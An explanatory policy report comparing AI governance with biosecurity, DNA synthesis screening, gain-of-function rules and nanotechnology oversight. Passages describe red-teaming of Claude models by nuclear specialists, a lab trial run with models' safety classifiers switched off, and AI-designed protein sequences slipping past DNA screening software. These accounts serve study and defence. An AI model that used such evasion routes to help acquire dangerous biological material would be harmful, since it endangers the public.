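The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, a figure cited by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The CRS's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety. The main exception is the select-agent law, which covers only a limited list of agents.

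A rule tied to federal funding would miss far more of frontier AI than of pathogen research, but the government might reach some AI developers through its contracts. The 2026 policy says that institutions without federal funding could affect their eligibility for contracts if they ignore its standards, and several AI companies want to sell to the government. A company could still give up those sales, while a law could apply to every developer, however it is funded.

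### What AI governance has borrowed

The most widely copied idea is that some research deserves extra attention because of what others could do with the results. Biologists call such work "dual use research of concern". In 2025, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues adapted the phrase in a paper on "capabilities of concern" in AI models trained on biological data. They wanted developers to focus their tests on capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, rather than treat all biological capabilities as equally dangerous.

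President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI similarly defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether someone could easily modify it to perform well at dangerous tasks, and it required the developers of such models to report their safety tests. The definition shared a weakness with gain-of-function policy, since "easily" left as much room for disagreement as "reasonably anticipated" had. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

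AI researchers have also started looking for safer methods. In 2024 researchers published a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking that serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, after removing the sensitive ones. Developers can use the questions to compare models without asking for instructions to build a weapon, much as a virologist might use a harmless virus carrying one protein from a dangerous one. Both substitutes have a similar drawback. A high score on related questions does not establish that a model could help with the real task.

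Risk-benefit review has been harder to carry over. The 2017 committee had to weigh an uncertain chance of a pandemic against uncertain benefits for vaccines and surveillance. The Congressional Research Service found that no single body collects records of laboratory accidents, so reviewers lacked basic figures on how often pathogens escape. Some researchers doubt that such reviews can be reliable, while others point out that people in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data. If AI companies or regulators recorded failed safeguards, thefts and misuse in a common format, later reviewers would have better evidence than the gain-of-function committees had.

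## DNA synthesis screening as a check on AI misuse

A government can also make AI misuse harder without regulating AI, by controlling something physical that an attacker would still need. For some biological attacks, that could be synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send, and scientists use it to study genes and develop vaccines. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe DNA synthesis as the key chokepoint because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

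AI can now do more of the digital work of designing viruses. In April 2025 the National Academy of Sciences reported that AI tools could not design a working virus from scratch. That September, according to *ADAPT*, researchers published the first working genomes designed entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. But these designs are only digital files, and Lu and Lewis note in *Governance strategies for biological AI* that the models' output needs extensive follow-up, usually in a laboratory.

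Screening works the same way whichever model a customer has used. It therefore still applies when someone has removed the safeguards from a model with published weights, a case that export controls and company policies handle badly.

### How a company checks an order

A DNA synthesis company checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or look into the customer further.

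Customers give the DNA synthesis company their institution, address and contact details, and the company compares their names with government lists. Anyone who orders a regulated sequence must also explain what it is for, and the company verifies that person's identity independently. If doubts remain, US guidance advises the company to contact the FBI.

Expert review is expensive, and Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that it has taken up a larger share of a company's costs as DNA has become cheaper to make. A company that skips the checks can therefore undercut its competitors. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that DNA providers are asking the government to regulate them, and this price advantage helps explain why.

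### From voluntary guidance to the 2026 policy

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company, ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended setting common screening standards and having federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them. The government took almost twenty years to adopt a policy that fully included these recommendations and added outside checks.

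In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a shared screening protocol. The government's guidance followed in 2010.

| Year | US document | Legal force | Shortest stretch to screen | Check on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Health department guidance | Voluntary | 200 units of double-stranded DNA | None |
| 2023 | Revised guidance | Voluntary | 50 units of DNA or RNA | None |
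| 2024 | White House framework | Condition of federal funding, from April 2025 | 200 units, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Suppliers vouched for themselves |
| 2026 | National policy | Condition of federal funding, fully in force from October 2027 | 50 units | The standards institute NIST tests them |

The 2024 framework came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Concern about AI had turned voluntary screening into a condition of funding, but it also tied the framework to an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. At that point, the agencies had not yet produced the technical standards and stress tests that the order called for. In May 2025 Trump asked for a replacement framework within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues found that some researchers no longer knew which rules applied.

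The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory), only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, use NIST-approved screening software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences to screen for and run mock attacks on suppliers and their software.

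The penalties resemble those in the July 2026 policy on high-risk research, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

### Whom the policy leaves out

The screening policy is enforced through research grants, as the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines were. This gives it wide reach among buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA.

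The remaining customers include private laboratories, companies and individuals. A person planning an attack alone is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy protects against such an attacker mainly if suppliers apply the same checks to everyone. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that many suppliers may apply them to everyone but are not required to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

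Congress could close this gap by passing a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, which would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen its orders. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that another industry would operate, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large manufacturers could benefit too much, because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

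### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Screening matters less if few people could use the DNA once they had it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks such as growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy.

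The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. Other results suggested a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and AI users generally got further through the steps of each task. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of about 0.75 to 2.6 times.

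The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested beginners with four hours of AI training, so it offers little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

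The trial did not test screening, because the researchers supplied the DNA and a working laboratory. But it suggests that in mid-2025 an inexperienced attacker would still have faced serious obstacles after getting the material. On that evidence, screening was one of several barriers, and it will matter more if AI lowers the others.

#### Newer models

The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under its ASL-3 safeguards the month before. The results are some evidence that this decision was cautious, although a small average benefit to novices does not rule out a large benefit to a few capable people.

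Models have improved since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's lower biological threshold, which concerns known kinds of weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds. These judgements rest largely on tests of the models, and the 2025 trial showed that good scores on such tests can overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. But Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, so it should give little reassurance about models released a year later.

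### Tests of the screening itself

Researchers have repeatedly checked whether suppliers catch dangerous orders. In a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies were willing to provide DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the 38 belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it said its members had screened them correctly.

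A supplier can reasonably trust a well-known laboratory, so the result does not show that a stranger would have received the same material. But an attacker could work at one or pretend to, and other buyers have had little trouble without such credentials. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* reports that a supplier sent a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome to its authors' shared office without asking any questions.

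AI has created a newer problem for screening software. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and several DNA companies reported that AI protein-design tools could produce sequences that some screening programs missed. The team helped develop a patch, and in a second test the patched programs flagged all but 3% of the dangerous orders.

This repair was much faster than the government's repair of its own rules, partly because the people who found the weakness worked with the companies that could fix it. But a patch protects only the suppliers that install it. According to Epstein and colleagues, interviews with 18 companies showed large differences in how sensitive their screening was. The interviewers blamed a lack of common oversight. NIST's tests could reduce those differences, at least among certified suppliers.

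### The loss and revival of the biosecurity offices

A screening policy needs officials who understand biosecurity, and in 2025 the US government lost many of them. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, summarising an investigation by *The Washington Post*, describes a team of about 30 people who coordinated federal work on biological threats at the end of the Biden administration. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. It also closed the White House pandemic office and a health security unit at the National Security Council, and broke up parts of the intelligence and homeland security departments that dealt with biological threats.

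Some of this capacity returned in 2026. The pandemic office reopened in the spring after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August, Politico reported that the White House was starting a new initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official amid growing concern about AI and biology. OpenAI had briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks.

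AI was therefore only part of the reason for the revival. The experts who spoke to *The Washington Post* still considered it insufficient. A White House official replied that the administration had been developing policy for over a year and was strengthening rules it considered too limited.

Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts stalled important biosecurity work at the health department, though it is hard to prove that the cuts delayed the screening policy. The episode also shows why an old institution may be unavailable when a new technology makes it useful. A president can reopen an office within months, but its former staff may have taken other jobs, and new officials need time to learn the work and earn the trust of scientists and companies.

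The new policy could run into the same difficulty. NIST has to write standards, test software and inspect how suppliers perform, all "subject to the availability of funding". The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether NIST would get the money (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*).

### The limits of controlling DNA

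Most suppliers worldwide are not subject to any binding rule. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that outsiders could identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wants more than 80% of providers to check both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

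Britain has only voluntary screening guidance. The European Union is considering a mandatory system with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, but is unlikely to adopt it before 2027. China has no national policy, though large Chinese manufacturers such as BGI belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC).

American rules can influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases and that rules covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The 2026 policy will probably achieve less because it covers only federally funded buyers, and a foreign supplier could screen those buyers' orders without screening anyone else's.

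Benchtop machines create a different gap because their owners can make DNA without ordering it from a company. Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that this rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many machines already in laboratories, but does not require them to.

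Gronvall also noted that scientists can alter DNA without having it synthesised from scratch, and argued for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Some biosecurity specialists go further and consider screening largely for show, because universities already oversee the research. But that oversight does little about people working outside universities, and screening may at least delay them while better defences are developed.

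Screening also has no counterpart for many other harms that worry governments. An attacker who uses a model such as Fable 5 to exploit software flaws needs a computer and an internet connection, and does not have to order anything from a supplier who could refuse. Once the model has answered, the main protection is for the owners of vulnerable software to fix it before someone attacks.

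## Nanotechnology's coordination offices and voluntary reporting schemes

Suppliers of synthetic DNA worked under voluntary guidance for about fifteen years before the US government made screening a condition of research funding. British and American regulators had earlier asked companies to voluntarily report the nanomaterials they made, but received few replies and took years to decide what to do next. The US nanotechnology programme had a permanent office for coordinating research, and Congress later created a very similar one for AI.

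### What the nanotechnology programme built

Bergeson and Hutton report in *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget* that the National Nanotechnology Initiative has received more than $45 billion since 2001. In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Congress gave the programme an advisory panel, an outside review every three years and a coordination office with full-time staff. The office prepares budget documents and organises meetings and workshops, according to the Initiative's *National Nanotechnology Coordination Office (NNCO)*. It has never had the power to approve or ban a product.

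The act also required research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, along with public discussions such as citizens' panels. The concerns it listed included the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

Committees at two international standards organisations, ISO and ASTM International, tried to define nanotechnology partly by its "unique" properties. They could not agree on what those properties were and settled on a size range of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, organised joint safety testing of 14 widely used nanomaterials.

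The European Commission recommended a definition of "nanomaterial" in 2011 and revised it in 2022. Since January 2020, companies that register a chemical under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, have had to describe its nanoscale forms separately.

### The 2003 and 2020 acts compared

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (United States Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2020) is structured much like the nanotechnology act.

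| | Nanotechnology act, 2003 | AI act, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination office | Supports the committees, answers enquiries, runs public outreach | The same duties |
| Advisory committee | Mostly from universities and industry; reports at least every two years | Also includes civil society and federal laboratories; reports at least every three years after the first year |
| Strategic plan | Due within one year, then updated every three years | Due within two years, then updated at least every three years |
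| Regular outside review | National Research Council, every three years | None; the advisory committee reviews progress |
| End date | None for the programme | January 2031 |

Some of the wording in the AI act is nearly identical to that of the 2003 nanotechnology act. Both require an office to promote access to the "technologies, innovations" and expertise that come out of the programme, and the AI act adds "best practices". This is good evidence of copying, though Congress may not have copied the 2003 act directly, since it had used the same design for quantum technology in 2018. The AI act also made permanent existing White House arrangements, including a committee set up in 2018 to coordinate federal AI work and regular updates of the AI research plan, which began in 2019.

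Coordination offices were easy to copy because they gave no agency new power over companies. They help a government decide which research to fund and avoid paying for the same work twice, but they give it no way to decide whether a company may release a dangerous model.

#### What happened to the AI office

The White House opened the National AI Initiative Office on 12 January 2021, according to LexBlog. Like the nanotechnology office, it supported committees and served as a point of contact. The government published an updated AI research plan in May 2023.

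Other bodies have since taken over much of the coordination. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the Chief AI Officer Council the main forum for coordinating how agencies adopt AI, although MeriTalk could find no current information about the council's status or members. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) described a dispute between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over the response to AI. The Initiative Office had no visible part in the 2026 decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although its legal basis runs until 2031.

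The older nanotechnology office has lasted better. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) names an official from the office as the coordinating committee's executive secretary. "Responsible development" still has its own spending category, according to The National Law Review's *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026). Both remain even though the President's science advisers recommended in 2023 that the government consider ending the required reviews and annual budget supplement (ExecutiveGov, 2023).

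Nanotechnology policy has remained mostly about research funding, which suits a coordination office. Once AI became an urgent security issue, officials with legal powers or direct access to the President were more useful than such an office.

### Britain's voluntary reporting scheme

In 2006 Britain's environment ministry, Defra, wanted to know which nanomaterials companies were making and whether they were safe. It consulted more than 120 organisations and received 37 replies. Some respondents called for compulsory reporting, because a voluntary scheme would depend on industry's willingness to take part. Companies worried that rivals would see their commercial secrets.

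Defra (2006) chose a voluntary reporting scheme, which opened that September for two years. It covered manufactured particles that were not fixed inside a solid and measured up to 200 nanometres in at least two dimensions. Producers, importers, users and universities could report them in any quantity. The form was long, but Defra welcomed partial answers and promised to keep commercial data confidential.

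The ministry said it lacked the evidence to justify compulsory reporting, but the voluntary scheme was one of its main ways of collecting that evidence. If companies didn't take part, the ministry would have little more evidence to justify compulsion than before.

Most companies stayed away from the UK's voluntary reporting scheme. *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007) reported that the scheme had received nine submissions by October 2007, seven from industry and two from academia. An official advisory committee had reviewed the scheme that July and recommended clearer guidance to raise participation. The total was still nine the following May, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008). The final count was 13 (UK Government, 2009). Britain had no reliable list of nanomaterials in use, so nobody could say what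 share of them the scheme had covered.

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended compulsory reporting. The government preferred to try a revised voluntary scheme and said it would reconsider if industry did not respond. In 2010 a House of Lords committee proposed a compulsory database of the food industry's nanotechnology research, citing the failure of voluntary schemes in Britain and elsewhere, according to Food Manufacture's *FSA gives thumbs up to nanotechnology database* (2010). The food regulator agreed to compile a database. But in the debate on *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010), a minister told the Lords he was hesitant about making companies report products still in development.

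Other governments made reporting mandatory. Since 2013, France has required companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year to declare it. The EU's REACH requirement followed in 2020.

### The EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its own voluntary programme in January 2008. The basic part gave companies six months to send information they already had, such as a material's properties, uses and hazards. The in-depth part asked them to pay for new safety tests. EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at more than 30 meetings.

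By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in the testing. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) compared the reports with two databases, one of nanomaterials for sale and one of consumer products, and concluded that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported.

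The databases were a rough guide, since they included foreign suppliers and sometimes relied on manufacturers' own claims. The agency therefore also counted the underlying chemicals, because one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. It found 91 chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form. The reports covered 28 of these, 13 of them only as research materials.

Very few submissions included studies of a material's toxicity or what became of it in the environment. The agency still called the programme successful so far, because it had learned about companies' safety practices and found some that should have filed legally required notices for new chemicals. In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), the Environmental Defense Fund judged the programme by what the agency needed for a safety assessment. This is the better test,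 because the programme was meant to support regulatory decisions.

The EPA did better with its existing powers. American law required companies to notify the agency before making a new chemical. In October 2008 the EPA stated that carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, were chemically distinct from graphite, so a company could not treat them as a substance already on the market. From 2005 to the end of 2008 the agency reviewed more than fifty notices for new nanoscale chemicals. Where necessary, it required protective equipment, further tests or limits on releases into the environment.

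A broader compulsory rule came in January 2017, eight years after the interim report. It required companies to report once on the nanoscale materials they already made or processed, and to notify the agency at least 135 days before making or processing a new one.

### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Nine more joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

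At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 published frameworks in 2025.

| Scheme | Request | Participants | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2006–2008 | Data on nanomaterials | 13 responses | Share of materials unknown |
| EPA, first year | Existing data; new safety tests | 29 for data, 4 for tests | About 10% of materials likely to be on the market |
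| White House, from 2023 | Commitments on testing, security and transparency | 16 companies | Average score of 53% |
| Seoul, from 2024 | A published safety framework | 20 companies | 12 frameworks by 2025 |

The percentages measure different things, so the AI companies were not necessarily five times as cooperative. Wang's score also depends on disclosure, so it could be low for a company that protects its weights well but says little about how, partly to avoid helping thieves.

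AI companies seem to have been more willing to sign up, partly because the leading developers are few and well known, so a refusal attracts attention. The EPA, by contrast, had to search databases to find out who might be making nanomaterials. The AI companies also gained publicity from a White House announcement and may have hoped to influence future laws, while a small coatings manufacturer that told the EPA about its particles gained very little.

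Outsiders can test a released model and check whether a company has published a safety framework, but they have no comparable way to inspect the company's security against theft. Given the low scores for weight protection, the public is therefore in much the same position as the EPA, which lacked toxicity data.

Lawmakers moved faster with AI as well. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to have safety frameworks, took effect about twenty months after the Seoul summit. The US framework for early government access to models is still voluntary for companies.

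### Counting particles and counting computation

A reporting rule has to define what people must report. The European Commission defines nanomaterials by size. Under its main test, a material made of solid particles is a nanomaterial if at least half of them, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.

Suppose two powders consist of round particles of the same density. In powder A, 60% of the particles are 50 nanometres wide and the rest are 500. In powder B, 40% are 50 nanometres wide and the rest are 150. A particle's mass grows with the cube of its width, so each large particle in powder A weighs 1,000 times as much as a small one.

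| | Powder A | Powder B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of particles under 100 nm, by number | 60% | 40% |
| Share of particles under 100 nm, by mass | 0.15% | 2.4% |
| Small particles per gram, compared with A | 1 | 16 |
| Nanomaterial under the EU definition? | Yes | No |

A worker who breathes in a milligram of powder B takes in sixteen times as many small particles as one who breathes in a milligram of powder A. If the small particles are the dangerous ones, powder B is the more hazardous of the two, yet only powder A meets the definition.

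The definition also includes many familiar substances. Ricardo Energy & Environment's *Support for 3rd regulatory review on nanomaterials* lists calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, among entries from the French register. Carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin like asbestos fibres, can meet the same definition. In a 2008 study at the University of Edinburgh, some nanotubes injected into mice produced reactions similar to those caused by asbestos. Britain's Royal Commission recommended that regulators focus on a material's properties and functions instead of its size.

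AI rules have used computation in a similar way. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common estimate of the total for a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data.

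| | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated calculations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Above the EU threshold? | Yes | No |

In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 did better than the Llama model on most measures, with less than a tenth of the computation. By late 2026 both were far behind the frontier, but the Llama model would still be above the threshold.

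Specialised models are another gap. Evo 2, which researchers used in designing the 2025 bacterial viruses, took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. A similar model trained on human viruses could be dangerous at the same scale. It might also fall outside the EU rule because it would not be a general-purpose model.

Regulators use such thresholds because they are easy to apply. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The EU act partly corrects for errors by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk and letting a developer argue that a model above it does not. Defra had similarly invited reports on particles above its 200-nanometre limit if they might be risky. A threshold works reasonably well for deciding which materials or models to examine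 more closely, but it cannot replace the examination.

### What the research on social effects left behind

Andrew Maynard, a scientist who co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, thinks the nanotechnology programme got much right. In an article for The Conversation, he and a co-author argue that it brought in people from outside the field, including activists and educators, who raised problems specialists might have missed. They say this work led to partnerships and standards that helped the technology succeed.

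They also complain that AI governance has ignored this experience, citing the White House's consultations with the heads of AI companies and Senate hearings that favoured technical experts. They argue that people who do not understand how a technology works can still understand what it may do to them.

Maynard helped run the system he praises, so he knows it in detail but also has a reason to think well of it. The public backlash that many people feared never came, but it is hard to show that public engagement prevented it. Most nanotechnology reached consumers inside ordinary products such as sunscreen, so there might have been no backlash anyway.

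Others were less impressed at the time. Ira Bennett and Daniel Sarewitz argued in *Too Little, Too Late?* (2006) that research on nanotechnology's social effects had started late and remained marginal to the main programme. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 that ethicists were spending too much effort on speculative possibilities, such as radical human enhancement, and treating them as imminent. British campaign groups told Defra in 2006 that the government was gathering evidence while doing little to keep nanomaterials out of the environment.

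The programme did train people who later worked on AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote about the oversight of nanotechnology and later about voluntary standards for AI. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) draws 15 lessons from biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI for governing quantum technology. In Britain, Jack Stilgoe studied public debate about nanotechnology, helped develop a widely used framework for "responsible innovation", and later joined the leadership of a national programme on responsible AI.

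The methods are harder to trace. In 2008, researchers funded by the nanotechnology programme held citizens' panels at six US sites, where ordinary people questioned experts and wrote recommendations on human enhancement. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained a model on the results. Both projects asked ordinary people for more than a reaction to a finished policy. But Anthropic used Polis, an online tool for finding points of agreement in large groups, and its method seems to owe more to online experiments with such tools than to the nanotechnology panels.

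There is less sign that public consultation has influenced government decisions. The 2020 act directed the AI programme to consult citizen groups and civil rights organisations, much as the 2003 act had called for public discussions. But neither act required officials to follow the public's advice, and in 2026 the US government decided on access to the most capable models largely in private talks with their developers.

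## People and lessons carried into AI governance

Gary Marchant and Jack Stilgoe studied nanotechnology before they turned to AI. Others have left older fields for jobs where they can influence an AI company or a government testing office. People who make these moves can bring knowledge to AI even if the institution that produced it never deals with AI. An agency can also lend its specialists for a particular task, and researchers can try to work out what one field should learn from another.

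### People who changed fields

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, to its board. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which advises on critical decisions across the company. OpenAI (2024) expected him to help protect its supercomputers, model weights and customer data, and to advise on using AI to detect cyberattacks, which was close to his earlier work. According to Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024), he was also the founding director of the university's defence institute.

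OpenAI's announcement describes what the company hoped to gain from Nakasone. His contribution is much harder to determine, because boards rarely publish the advice they receive.

After the appointment, Edward Snowden told people never to trust OpenAI or its products, Roytburg (2024) reported in Fortune. An appointment does not show that a company will give its users' data to an intelligence agency. But many cryptographers already distrusted the NSA because of Dual_EC, so the appointment hurt the company's reputation somewhat while adding security expertise.

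Jason Matheny came to AI partly from biosecurity. He had worked at the Center for Biosecurity, an American research group, and directed the research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2019 he founded a centre at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security, and in 2022 he became head of RAND. RAND later published Vermeer's comparison of AI with older technologies. It also published an experiment on whether chatbots helped teams plan biological attacks, which found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. These subjects fit Matheny's background, but RAND had studied nuclear and biological threats for decades before he arrived.

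The contribution of Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is easier to trace. In 2022 she and researchers at OpenAI published a hazard analysis of Codex, an early model for writing code. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to list the ways a system could cause harm and judge how likely and serious each one is. Anyone can compare the Codex study with older hazard analyses and see what the researchers kept or changed. Khlaaf later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises AI companies.

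#### Three leaders at the government's testing office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had several leaders in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was briefly its director. MeriTalk, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the administration asked him to resign after the White House realised where he had worked.

Chris Fall replaced him in April. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. This experience could have helped CAISI work with the agencies whose specialists it needed. But in July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall had resigned after three months. CAISI was still working out its standards when he left.

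Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, then also took charge of CAISI, according to MeriTalk. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, where his research included atomic force microscopy, which examines surfaces at the nanoscale (NIST, 2026). That research gave him experience with nanotechnology but not with governing it. People with a background in an older field do not always know how officials regulated it.

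These are all prominent appointments, so they can't be used to estimate how many people in AI governance came from older fields. A useful count would cover everyone at a defined group of institutes and companies, including junior staff, and would separate people who had regulated a technology from those who had only worked with it.

### How nuclear specialists helped build a classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop others from acquiring them. An AI company cannot easily check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because its staff are not allowed to know most of them, but the NNSA has people who know them.

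In April 2024, NNSA specialists began "red-teaming" Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it misbehave so that the company could fix the weaknesses. They worked in a top-secret computing environment. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The specialists later tested a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

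After a year of this, the two organisations built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes the process:

1. Using what its testers had learned, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy.
2. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
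3. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
4. They generated test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
5. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier before testing it again.

The test prompts were artificial because the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 prompts.

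#### What the test results mean

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and did not flag any harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

0.052 × *h* = 0.038,

so *h* is about 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still, by luck, make no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts.

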